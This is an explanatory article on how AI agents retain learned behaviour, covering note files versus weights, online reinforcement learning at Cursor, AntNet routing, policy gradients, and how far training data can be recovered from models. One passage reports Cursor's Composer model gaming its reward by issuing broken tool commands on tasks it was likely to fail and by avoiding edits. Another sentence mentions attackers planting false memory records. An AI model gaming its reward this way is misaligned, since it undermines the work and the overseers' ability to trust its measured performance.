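# Learned behaviour stored in weights, adapters and routing probabilities

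## Two places an agent can keep what it has learned

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, usually with a large language model choosing each one. An agent in regular use meets the same problems repeatedly, and it can draw on earlier experience in two ways. It can keep a record of what happened and read it later. Alternatively, its developers can train the model on that experience, which changes the numbers inside the model so that it acts differently even with no record to read. Most deployed agents in late 2026 rely on records. Training during use is rarer, though at least one company has done it several times a day. Such training makes it harder to find out afterwards what a model has learned and from which experience.

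### The vocabulary in one example

When an agent books train tickets on a railway company's website, its model receives an input at each step, called the context, consisting of the text of the current page, the user's request and some instructions from the developer. From the context, the model computes a probability for each possible output, including outputs that stand for actions such as pressing a button. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A very simple program could store its policy as a table with one row per situation, but a language model uses a network that computes the probabilities by combining the context with billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. The probabilities change only if the weights or the context change.

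A network's weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them little by little until the network scores better on some measure, such as predicting the next word of a text or completing a booking. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of data. The base model is the model before fine-tuning.

Suppose the ticket page has a "Quick buy" button that always ends in an error and a "Choose seat" button that works. The base model gives "Quick buy" a probability of, say, 0.6. The agent presses it, gets the error, goes back, presses "Choose seat" and buys the ticket. That sequence of situations, actions and results is a path, also called a trajectory.

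One remedy is for the agent to save a note, "Quick buy fails on this site", to a file. On the next booking, the surrounding software copies the note into the context. This extra sentence lowers the probability of pressing "Quick buy" to perhaps 0.05 without changing the weights. Anyone can open the file, and if someone deletes the note, the probability returns to 0.6.

To get the same result through training, the developer runs many bookings, scores each by whether it produced a ticket, and adjusts the weights to make the actions in successful bookings more likely. Afterwards the model gives "Quick buy" a probability of 0.05 on the same page with no note in the context. The behaviour remains even if the developer deletes the logs of the practice bookings. The developer can't remove the lesson by deleting a line, because it is stored as changes to weights that the model also uses on every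 other page.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes an agent's choice as a formula that keeps the two places apart:

aₜ = π_θ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, xₜ is the current input, gₜ is the agent's goals, Mₜ is its accumulated memory, R is the procedure that retrieves the parts of memory relevant to the input, and π is the policy, with weights θ. A second formula updates M after each step using the input, the action, the feedback and any reward, without changing θ. Either writing a note, which changes M, or training, which changes θ, can lower "Quick buy" to 0.05, so someone who sees only the agent's clicks cannot tell which one caused the drop.

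### Parametric memory and the episodic store

Parametric memory is the effect of past experience on a model's parameters, with no separate record. An episodic store is a collection of records of particular past events, kept outside the model. Software retrieves entries from the store and adds them to the model's context.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, set out the distinction for language models in the terms that researchers still use. They credited earlier systems with combining the two kinds of memory. Their own system answered factual questions with BART-large, a text-generating network of 400 million parameters, and an index of Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million passages. They called BART's parameters the parametric memory and the index the non-parametric memory. A retriever compared the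 question with the passages and picked the closest matches, and BART then received the question with a passage attached. In simplified form, the probability of an answer y to a question x was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

The factor p_η is the retriever's probability for a passage z, and p_θ is BART's probability for the answer given the question and that passage. The passage is Wikipedia text, which a person can read and replace. What BART learned in its earlier training affects the formula only through its parameters, θ.

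The experiments show that θ contributes on its own. On one standard set of questions, the system still gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. When the researchers gave BART the words "The Sun" and no document, it continued with the title *The Sun Also Rises*. But Lewis and colleagues noted that developers cannot easily extend or revise knowledge stored this way, and that it gives little insight into where a prediction came from. They could update the system's answers more easily by swapping in a different version of the index.

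The agent's store Du describes contains tool-call logs, observations, user corrections and partial plans, rather than encyclopedia entries. These records have an effect only if retrieval finds them. For example, when a user asks "Why did that crash?", the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but a search for the most similar sentence may return something else. Parametric memory avoids this problem because it has no lookup step.

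Psychologists have long distinguished remembering an event from having a skill. A cyclist, for example, may have forgotten every lesson and still be able to ride. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces the vocabulary of agent memory to Endel Tulving's 1972 distinction between episodic and semantic memory, and to later models of cognition that separated facts from procedural rules.

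An agent can keep skills outside its weights. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves each working routine as JavaScript code with a plain-language description, and runs the code again when a new task needs it. Du classes this code as procedural memory, yet a person can read it line by line. General rules can also be stored as records outside the model. For example, an agent may condense three dated entries about a user correcting its date format into the single rule that the user prefers day before month.

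Content can also move from a store into weights. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a language model that reads retrieved documents and acts as teacher, while a separate trainable component learns to shift the same model's predictions in the direction the documents would have. After training, the system can reuse the information without an online search, but it no longer has a retrieved passage that a reader could check.

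### Three meanings of "path"

In work on agents, a path is the series of steps an agent takes in the world, as in the booking above. In research on network architecture, it is the route one input takes through a network. The route matters most in a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain many sub-networks (the experts), only a few of which process each token (a word or piece of a word). There the route is the list of experts that handled the token, layer by layer. In the study of training, a path is the sequence of updates that takes the weights from their starting values to their final ones.

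The ticket agent has all of these. A booking of six clicks is one path in the world. To choose each click, the model processes hundreds of tokens, and each token takes its own route through the layers. Training on ten thousand bookings moves the weights through a long series of small updates. A log of the clicks does not show which experts were active, and saved copies of the weights do not include the clicks. Below, "path record" means a stored, readable copy or description of the agent's steps in the world.

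### Learning before release and learning in use

Most of what a commercial model learns enters its weights before release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the news outlet Transformer, describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the network on a very large amount of data, then adjust its behaviour with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores the model's answers using people's judgements. They then fix the weights, so a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them.

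An agent therefore keeps what it learns later in notes. Claude, Anthropic's model, seems to remember its users because the system stores chat information in a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. The model has to reread such material on every request because none of it stays in the network once the request ends (Hernández-Lobato, 2026, *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*).

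Developers have good reasons for this arrangement. Training on new material can overwrite what a network learned before. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago and named it catastrophic forgetting. Transformer adds that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily push a model towards racism. Notes let an agent adapt without either risk, but Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant a false record during one ordinary session and have it take effect much later.

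People disagree about whether notes will be enough. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that developers are wasting their best data. It estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes into serving users, which does almost nothing to improve the model, although only real use reveals the mistakes it makes inside organisations. The essay also gives the opposing case, that an agent might learn a job by reading its own history if its context could hold six months of work, which is how long new employees often need to become useful. It replies that a context cannot keep growing with every user, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise. The claim about generalising relies on a comparison with human learning, and experiments that give notes and training the same experience are a better test of it.

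Several research systems change their weights while in use. In Google's Titans design, a small memory module adjusts its own weights when its input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Hernández-Lobato proposes a network that generates small weight changes from a live conversation and revises them as the conversation continues. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a case from November in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions run this way. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The newspaper found no independent replication.

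Commercial systems work more slowly, by collecting feedback from many users, retraining the model, and replacing it. The startup Trajectory does this for other businesses. According to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, which relays a TechCrunch report from November 2026, a customer connects an openly available model to its own application, and Trajectory retrains the model on feedback about its work. Harvey and Rogo use the service for legal and financial tasks. MediaPost reports that Trajectory was retraining models weekly around its launch and aimed to update them every hour or after every interaction.

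The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates its training with a simpler scoring rule than the one actually used: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model trained on this score should learn to show nothing below that point, without anyone writing the threshold into it. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update, whereas Jain writes that most providers release a new model every few months. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

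In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, a full coding agent. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, computes an adjustment to all the model's weights, and tests the new version. If it passes, Cursor releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's code edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, and the effects are modest.

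Cursor at first discarded every training example in which its model, Composer, had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts could never earn a negative score. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Nobody had instructed it to do either. Cursor's engineers noticed the second habit when monitoring showed that the share of responses containing edits was falling, and they changed the reward to stop it.

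## How rewarded paths become choice probabilities and the paths are discarded

Training turned Composer's scored attempts into changes to billions of weights, too many for anyone to follow by hand. An older program, described in Di Caro and Dorigo's *AntNet* (1998), learned in a similar way with tables small enough to read. It directs data through a computer network. Small exploring packets try routes, adjust the probabilities at the places they passed, and then disappear along with their records of the route.

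### One cycle of AntNet

Data crosses a network in packets that hop from node to node, and each node must choose which neighbour gets a packet next. An AntNet node chooses with a routing table, which has a row for each final destination and, in each row, a probability for every neighbour. If node 1 is next to nodes 2 and 5, its row for destination 4 might give both neighbours a probability of 0.5. Each row is a small policy. The situation is the packet's current node and its destination, the action is the next hop, and the probabilities add up to 1.

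The exploring packets are the "ants" of the name. At regular intervals each node sends a forward ant towards some destination, favouring destinations that receive a lot of traffic. Suppose an ant leaves node 1 for node 4 and travels through nodes 2 and 3. At each node it picks the next hop at random, using the probabilities in the table, adjusted to favour links with short queues. It waits in the same queues as ordinary data, so it is subject to the same delays. Along the way it builds a path record, which lists every node it visits and the time it took to get there.

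At node 4 the forward ant passes its list to a new backward ant, and the program deletes the forward ant. The backward ant returns through nodes 3, 2 and 1, taking one entry off the list at each stop to find its way. At each node it raises the probability of the link that the forward ant used to get to node 4. When the backward ant reaches node 1, the list is empty and the program deletes the ant too.

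The update at each node is:

P ← P + r(1 − P) for the link the ant used

P ← P − rP for every other link in the same row

The used link gains as much probability as the other links lose together, so the row still adds up to 1. The number r, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how good the trip was. The best possible travel time is unknown because it changes with the traffic, so each node compares the trip with its own record of recent trips. For each destination, it keeps the running average and variance of trip times, along with the best recent time. If the best recent time is 40 milliseconds and the new trip took 80, the main part of the score is 0.7 × 40/80 = 0.35. A smaller part, worth at most 0.3, depends on how far the trip exceeded the best time relative to the usual spread. If that spread is 20 milliseconds, this part is 0.3 × 20/(20 + 40) = 0.1, and the total is 0.45. A final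 formula then reduces the differences between low scores and increases those between high scores.

Even a slow trip gets a small positive r. A link loses probability only when ants reinforce its competitors, so the table combines how good the trips were with how many there were. Starting from 0.5, one trip with r = 0.36 raises a link to 0.68, and so do two trips with r = 0.2. Di Caro and Dorigo also tried giving every trip the same r, and the method still worked moderately well because ants on fast routes came back more often.

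In simulations of networks with 8 to 57 nodes, Di Caro and Dorigo found that AntNet performed better than the established routing methods they compared it with. The nodes could route traffic well without storing any complete route. Their running averages describe travel times and don't record which nodes an ant passed through. AntNet discards the paths because it has no further use for them, but an operator could copy each ant's list to a file before the backward ant used it up, without changing the routing.

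### Different histories with the same table

A smaller example shows exactly what the table loses. A maze has two junctions in sequence, each with a left and a right branch, and both branches of the first junction lead to the second. The agent uses counts instead of AntNet's rule. Each branch starts with a count of 1, and every rewarded trip adds 1 to each branch it used. The probability of choosing a branch is its count divided by the total count at that junction.

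Agent A makes the rewarded trips LL, LL and RR, where LL means left at both junctions. Agent B makes the rewarded trips LL, LR and RL.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded trips | LL, LL, RR | LL, LR, RL |
| Counts at junction 1 (left, right) | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Counts at junction 2 (left, right) | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Probability of left at each junction | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability that the next trip is RR | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

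The two agents will now behave identically. Agent B will go right twice on 16% of its trips, although it has never done so. Agent A has succeeded only by turning the same way twice, yet it will now mix its turns on 48% of its trips (24% LR and 24% RL). If mixed trips always fail in its maze, the table has lost the rule that both turns must match.

An auditor who found these counts, and somehow knew that they came from three rewarded trips, could narrow down what happened. Of the 64 possible sequences of three trips, only nine produce these counts: three orderings of agent A's trips and six of agent B's. The auditor could rule out the other 55 but couldn't tell from the table which of the nine occurred.

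How much information the table loses depends on which situations get their own row. Suppose the agent keeps separate counts at the second junction for trips that began with left and trips that began with right. Agent A then has counts of 3 for left and 1 for right after a left turn, and 1 for left and 2 for right after a right turn. Agent B has 2 for each after a left turn, and 2 for left and 1 for right after a right turn. The probability of RR is now 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, for agent A and 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13, for agent B. The tables now differ, and agent A has partly learned to repeat its first turn, but the order of the trips is still lost. The tables are also larger. A maze with ten successive junctions needs 10 rows under the simple scheme and 1,023 if every row depends on all the earlier turns.

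A language model resembles the larger table because its context usually contains the earlier steps of the task, so it can learn that the right second action depends on the first. But it uses the same weights for every context, where the table has a separate row for each. Training on one context can therefore disturb what the model learned from another.

### When the order of experience leaves a trace

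Unlike counting, AntNet's rule gives a result that depends on the order of the trips. Suppose a node has two links, left and right, each with probability 0.5, and r is 0.2 every time. If an ant reinforces left, the probability of left rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the next ant reinforces right, the probability of left falls to 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48. In the reverse order, the probability of left first falls to 0.4 and then rises to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The more recent trip has more influence because each update shrinks the effect of all earlier ones to 80% of what it was. After ten more updates, a reinforcement retains about 11% of its original effect.

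The final number therefore contains some information about the sequence. Two updates can produce four results: 0.68 for left twice, 0.52 for right then left, 0.48 for left then right, and 0.32 for right twice. Anyone who knew the starting value and r could work out the order from the table.

If r = 0.5 and a computer could store unlimited digits, a single probability would record every choice ever reinforced at a node, in order. Each update halves the old probability and adds 0.5 if the ant reinforced left. In binary, this moves all the digits one place to the right and writes the newest choice in front, with 1 for left and 0 for right. For example, the starting value of 0.5 is 0.1 in binary. Reinforcing left gives 0.11, which is 0.75, and then reinforcing right gives 0.011, which is 0.375.

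Past trips are much harder to recover from a real AntNet table, because r changes with every trip and the node keeps no list of its past values. Computers also round numbers, so different sequences of trips can leave the same value. With r fixed at 0.2, ten updates have 1,024 possible sequences, and all of their results lie between about 0.05 and 0.95, where a table rounded to two decimals has only about 90 values. Some updates erase the past altogether. A trip that equals the best recent time gives r = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and the rule then sets the used link to 1 and all others to 0, whatever their previous values.

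### The same idea in a neural network

A neural network has no row of probabilities to adjust, so a learning rule has to work out how changing each weight would affect the chosen action. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a family of such rules, called REINFORCE. His simplest case is a unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. After a reward r, p changes by ρr(y − p), where y is the output and ρ sets the step size. So p rises by ρr(1 − p) if the output was 1 and falls by ρrp if it was 0. This is AntNet's rule for a node with two links, with ρr in place of AntNet's r.

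Ant System is a relative of AntNet that looks for short tours through a set of cities. Meuleau and Dorigo (2002) showed in *Ant Colony Optimization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that its updates approximate the kind of step Williams described, and they built a modified version that is an exact case of REINFORCE.

For a network that takes many actions before it gets a reward, the rule is:

θ ← θ + η R Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

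As in Du's formula, θ stands for the weights, and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability for the action aₜ in the situation sₜ. The learning rate η is a small number that limits the size of each change, R is the reward for the whole path, and Σₜ adds up the contributions of all the steps t. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, which has one number per weight for how strongly, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would affect the quantity after ∇. The formula therefore changes the weights to make the actions on the path more likely, with larger changes for larger rewards.

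The logarithm is there because of how the probability of a path is built up. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its actions and of everything the environment did in response. A logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's part drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the weights. The developer wants to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible paths h of Pr(h) · R(h). The gradient of this sum is:

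Σₕ Pr(h) · R(h) · ∇ log Pr(h)

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of R Σₜ ∇ log π over the paths the agent would take. The agent can't try every path, but each attempt gives a random estimate of this average. A single estimate may point the wrong way, but Williams proved that, on average, these updates never point in a direction that lowers the expected reward.

The learner doesn't need to store the path as a list, even while it is learning. In Williams's version for tasks with many steps, the learner keeps a running total for each weight and adds that weight's gradient to it at every step. When the reward arrives, the learner multiplies each total by the reward and uses the result to change the weight.

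### What survives the sum

Peshkin and Savova's *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Routing* applies this formula to packet routing, using a table of adjustable scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. The gradient is 1 − π for the action taken, −π for each alternative in the same situation, and 0 for every situation the path never reached.

In the two-junction maze, all the scores start equal, so every probability is 0.5. Let η and R both be 1. A rewarded LR trip adds 0.5 to the score for left at the first junction and subtracts 0.5 from the score for right. At the second junction it does the opposite. A rewarded RL trip makes the same changes with the signs reversed. Developers usually add up the updates from a batch of paths before applying them, and the updates from LR and RL sum to zero. The updates from LL and RR also cancel. The agent could therefore make all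 four trips in one batch, earn a reward on each, and end up with the parameters it started with.

If the developer applies the updates one at a time, the result depends on the order. After LL, the probability of left rises from 0.5 to 0.73 at both junctions. RR then lowers it to 0.39, below its starting value, because the formula makes a larger correction when the rewarded action was unlikely.

A batch leaves only one number per weight, the net change. This sum doesn't show how many paths contributed, which steps belonged to the same path, or whether a change came from one large reward or several small ones. It also doesn't depend on the order in which a path's steps are added. In a language model, the order of the steps still has some effect, because the gradient at each step depends on the context, which includes the earlier steps.

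A large network has far more places to hold information than the maze does. A booking of six clicks produces an update with billions of numbers, so someone who knew the starting weights might learn a lot about the booking from that update alone. Recovering a single booking becomes much harder once training has added together the updates from ten thousand bookings, each calculated with slightly different weights.

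The formula also applies the reward to every step, whether or not it helped. When the ticket agent buys a ticket after first trying "Quick buy", a reward of 1 makes that failed click more likely along with "Choose seat". Only comparison with other attempts can distinguish the useful click from the wasted one. Williams's rule allows for this comparison by subtracting a baseline, such as the average of past rewards, from the reward, so that results below the baseline make the actions that led to them less likely.

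Developers of language models often use a method called GRPO, which calculates the baseline from a group of attempts at the same problem. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each answer. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and uses this number in place of R. If four of eight attempts succeed, the successes count as +1 and the failures as −1. If all eight succeed, none did better than the average, so every attempt counts as zero and the reward part of the update disappears.

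### Training on saved successful paths

A developer can also save the successful paths and train the model to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed examples, and its update is the same formula without the reward:

θ ← θ + η Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

If rewards are either 1 or 0 and the model has just produced the paths, a single supervised step on the successful paths is identical to a step of the basic policy gradient. Failed paths have R = 0 and contribute nothing to either step.

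The methods differ as training continues. Supervised fine-tuning usually reuses the same saved paths several times, each time making those exact sequences of words and actions more likely. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt the task again, so the next update comes from new paths, which may reach the same result in different words. As Liu and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning never repeatedly trains the model towards one particular text. Supervised fine-tuning therefore presumably leaves a clearer imprint of individual examples.

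Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the imprints directly in *From Representation to Readout*. They used Qwen2-7B, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model, and a set of mathematics problems with written solutions. They mixed 64 of the problems into the training data and held back another 64. One copy of the model learned the written solutions by supervised fine-tuning. Another learned by GRPO, with a reward that depended almost entirely on whether the final answer was correct. Both copies encountered the 64 mixed-in problems equally often.

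The researchers then tried to tell the training problems from the others by how well each model predicted the written solution. They measured the chance that a randomly picked training problem scores higher than a randomly picked one from the other group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.908 after two passes of supervised fine-tuning and 0.494 after the matching amount of reinforcement learning.

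Reinforcement learning had still changed the model. It became noticeably worse at predicting the written solutions, by almost the same amount for both groups of problems. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-back problems. This is weak evidence, because each group had only 64 problems and the margin of error on the gap nearly reaches zero. The written solutions that the test checked for also played no part in reinforcement learning, since the reward did not depend on them and the model learned from solutions it generated itself. Dai and colleagues therefore show that the supplied text left almost no detectable trace, but they did not test whether the model's own paths left one.

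### How much of a path anyone can recover

A trained policy stores no paths that can be looked up. The owner of a note file can search it for a booking made on 3 March, read what happened and check whether anything is missing, but a policy's weights have no such entries. Parts of a path may still remain in the weights, because networks can memorise long passages of text word for word.

Reinforcement learning leaves evidence of which tasks the model practised. Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each candidate problem from a model before and after training, then measured how far its success rate had changed and how far its behaviour had drifted. The method distinguished practised problems from unpractised ones with a score of around 0.8 on the same scale as above. In this main test, the auditor also had labelled examples of the same kind of problem to learn from. The method worked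 less well on problems that the original model could already solve reliably, which fits the GRPO calculation, since uniform success produces little or no update. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes a related attack on models that learn by having a stronger model grade their attempts. It also uses fresh attempts at each candidate task and doesn't need the ones from training. In both cases the auditor has to supply a candidate task, and finds out whether the model practised it but not what the model did during training.

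Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered the text of some training problems without candidate texts to start from. They used Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that had learned to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning on a public set of questions and answers. They prompted it 100,000 times with only the standard opening of a conversation. The model consistently wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and then an answer. Some of the questions matched the training data word for word.

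Barbero and colleagues compared the model with its version before reinforcement learning and found that many of the training questions had become more probable. For some, the probability had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of a million. The policy-gradient formula gives no obvious reason for this, because a question is part of the situation sₜ, and the update raises the probability of the actions taken in that situation, not of the situation itself. The researchers could not explain the mechanism.

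The recovered reasoning is harder to interpret because the training set contained only questions and answers. The model produced its chains of reasoning during training. The researchers could check a recovered question against the public data, but they had no record of those chains to compare the reasoning with. A chain that the model writes today may closely repeat one that earned a reward in training, or it may be new. Without a saved copy of the original, an auditor could not prove that a recovered chain matched it, even if the match was exact.

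A developer who wants to prevent such recovery must take deliberate steps. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) sets out what a formal guarantee would require when a program checks the model's answers. Differential privacy means that adding or removing one training problem may change the probability of any resulting set of weights only slightly, within limits the developer chooses. GRPO complicates this because changing one reward changes the score of every attempt in the group. But it compares only attempts at the same problem, so, given the current weights, the gradient from one problem doesn't depend on the other problems. The developer can therefore cap the size of each problem's gradient and add random noise to hide its remaining influence. The model's attempts affect the weights only through that gradient, so the cap also limits how much of those attempts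 the weights can retain.

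## How one set of weights holds many lessons at once

A network has no separate row for each situation, so the lessons from ten thousand bookings all share the same weights. The simplest model of this kind of storage is the linear associative memory, a matrix of weights that returns a stored value when multiplied by the matching key.

### Two lessons in two numbers

Suppose the ticket agent uses two railway sites. "Quick buy" works on site A, so it should score +1 there, but fails on site B, where it should score −1. The agent describes each page with two numbers, called the key: (1, 0) for site A and (0.6, 0.8) for site B. It also has two weights, together called W. It scores "Quick buy" on a page by multiplying each number in the key by the matching weight and adding the results.

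The memory stores its lessons as a sum:

W = Σ v kᵀ

Here k is a key, v is its value, and ᵀ turns the key into a row of numbers. Each value in this example is a single number, so each term is the key multiplied by its value. The two lessons give W = 1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). The agent now scores "Quick buy" at 0.4 on site A and at 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.4 on site B. Both scores have the right sign but are weaker than the stored values of 1 and −1.

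The scores are weak because the keys overlap. Multiplying the keys number by number and adding the results gives 0.6, so 60% of each lesson leaks into the other, an effect called interference. Site A's score is its own +1 plus 0.6 times site B's −1, which is 0.4. If the keys were (1, 0) and (0, 1), they would not overlap and the memory would return both values exactly. Overlap also lets an agent generalise. An agent that had learned only about site A would score "Quick buy" at 0.6 on site B, which would be a good guess if the two sites worked the same way.

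Error correction can store both values exactly, but storing each lesson once is not enough here. For each lesson, the memory computes the error, v − Wk, where Wk is the current score, and stores only that error under the key. Starting from zero, the lesson about site A sets W to (1, 0). Site B now scores 0.6 when it should score −1, so the error is −1.6, and storing it changes W to (0.04, −1.28). Site B then scores exactly −1, but site A's score has fallen from 1 to 0.04, so the new lesson has almost erased the old one.

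Returning to site A repairs its score and disturbs site B's, though by less than before. If the agent keeps alternating between the sites, site A's score at the end of each round is 0.04, 0.65, 0.88, 0.96 and 0.98. W approaches (1, −2), which gives exactly 1 for site A and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for site B. If the agent never returns to site A, the score there stays at 0.04. This lasting drop is a minimal example of catastrophic forgetting, which is why developers often mix old examples into new training.

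The first two lessons determine both weights. With W at (1, −2), a third site with the key (0.8, 0.6) scores −0.4 whether "Quick buy" works there or not, and changing W to correct that score would spoil at least one of the other two. Large networks can hold many more lessons with little interference, since two random keys of 400 numbers each typically overlap by only about 0.05. But real pages with similar text tend to get similar keys rather than random ones, so lessons about similar pages interfere most.

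A training step on one layer of a network has the same form as error correction. It adds an error signal multiplied by the layer's input to the layer's weights. But training also changes the inputs, which act as keys, because it adjusts the earlier layers that compute them.

### A map instead of a lookup table

A network can also store what it learns by changing the keys, according to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025). In an associative memory, each item has an arbitrary key and W is a lookup table of the pairs that belong together. In what the paper calls geometric memory, the network adjusts the items' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, until related items lie close together. The result is like a map drawn from a list of roads, which also shows the distance between towns that no single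 road joins.

The researchers tested this with a path-star graph, in which many paths of equal length lead out from a central root and never meet again. Given the leaf at the end of one path, the model has to write out the path from the root to that leaf. Only the first step is hard, because the root can have thousands of branches and every later node has just one continuation. In an earlier experiment, models received a small new graph in their context each time and chose the first branch at random.

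Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on one large graph that never appeared in its context. Some training examples gave a node and asked for one of its neighbours, covering every link in both directions. Others gave a leaf and asked for the whole path, but covered only some of the leaves. The researchers then tested the model on the remaining leaves, whose paths it had seen only as separate links.

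On graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes, with paths of 6 to 10 steps, accuracy on these unseen paths ranged from well above chance to perfect. In a harder version, the path examples covered 75% of the leaves and gave only the first node after the root. The model could name the first node for unseen leaves with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

A lookup table contains all the information needed for this task. Starting from the leaf, the model could look up the previous node, then the one before that, up to ten times. This is hard to learn because the number of possible chains of lookups grows exponentially with the length of the path, and a chain that is almost right scores no better than any other wrong one, so the gradient doesn't point toward the right chain. The training examples in the harder version showed no intermediate steps. When the embeddings were frozen, which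 left the model with only a lookup table, it failed to learn the task.

If the embeddings form a map, the same task takes one step. Suppose the nodes on one path have embeddings near (1, 0) and those on another near (0, 1). A leaf at (0.9, 0.1) has an overlap of 0.74 with the first node on its own path, at (0.8, 0.2), but only 0.18 with the first node on the other path, at (0.1, 0.9). The model picks the first node with the largest overlap. In the trained networks, a leaf's embedding was closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of first nodes on other paths.

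It is unclear why the networks form a map rather than a lookup table. They had room for a table, and on small graphs a table took only two training steps to form, compared with about 100 for a map. The map also isn't always more compact. Yet a weaker map formed even when the researchers trained a network only on single links. The researchers could partly explain this in a much simpler network, but not in a Transformer.

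The evidence comes from artificial graphs, so it doesn't establish how a language model stores what an agent learned from bookings. If a language model stores lessons in the same way, an agent could act on a connection between two experiences that appears in neither path record. Correcting one lesson would also be harder, because moving one point on a map changes its distance to all the others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this may limit how well knowledge can be edited or removed, and that a map may also produce false associations.

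### How many weights a lesson changes

A lesson may occupy only a small part of a network. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96.0% of the parameters had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86% of the parameters were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

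The researchers then repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run, and the models did as well or better on the tests. In one run, about 20% of the weights changed consistently, about 70% never changed, and 8% received updates that cancelled out, as the updates from the LR and RL trips did in the maze.

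Reinforcement learning changed few weights, but the changes were scattered over almost every matrix in the network and were nearly full-rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of v kᵀ terms that add up to it, so it measures how complicated a change is, while sparsity measures how few weights the change touches. Adding 0.01 to each number on the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix alters only 0.1% of the weights but takes 1,000 terms, whereas adding 0.01 to every number in the matrix takes one term.

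Later work attributes much of this sparsity to rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that the gradients are dense, but the changes disappear when the software converts the weights to BF16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For example, adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 has no effect on the copy that the model runs on. The software keeps a more precise copy for training, which does record the change, and if enough similar changes accumulate there, the running copy eventually changes too. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured sparsity in a 30-billion-parameter model under five training set-ups and found that it was weak in a 32-bit format and strongest in an 8-bit one.

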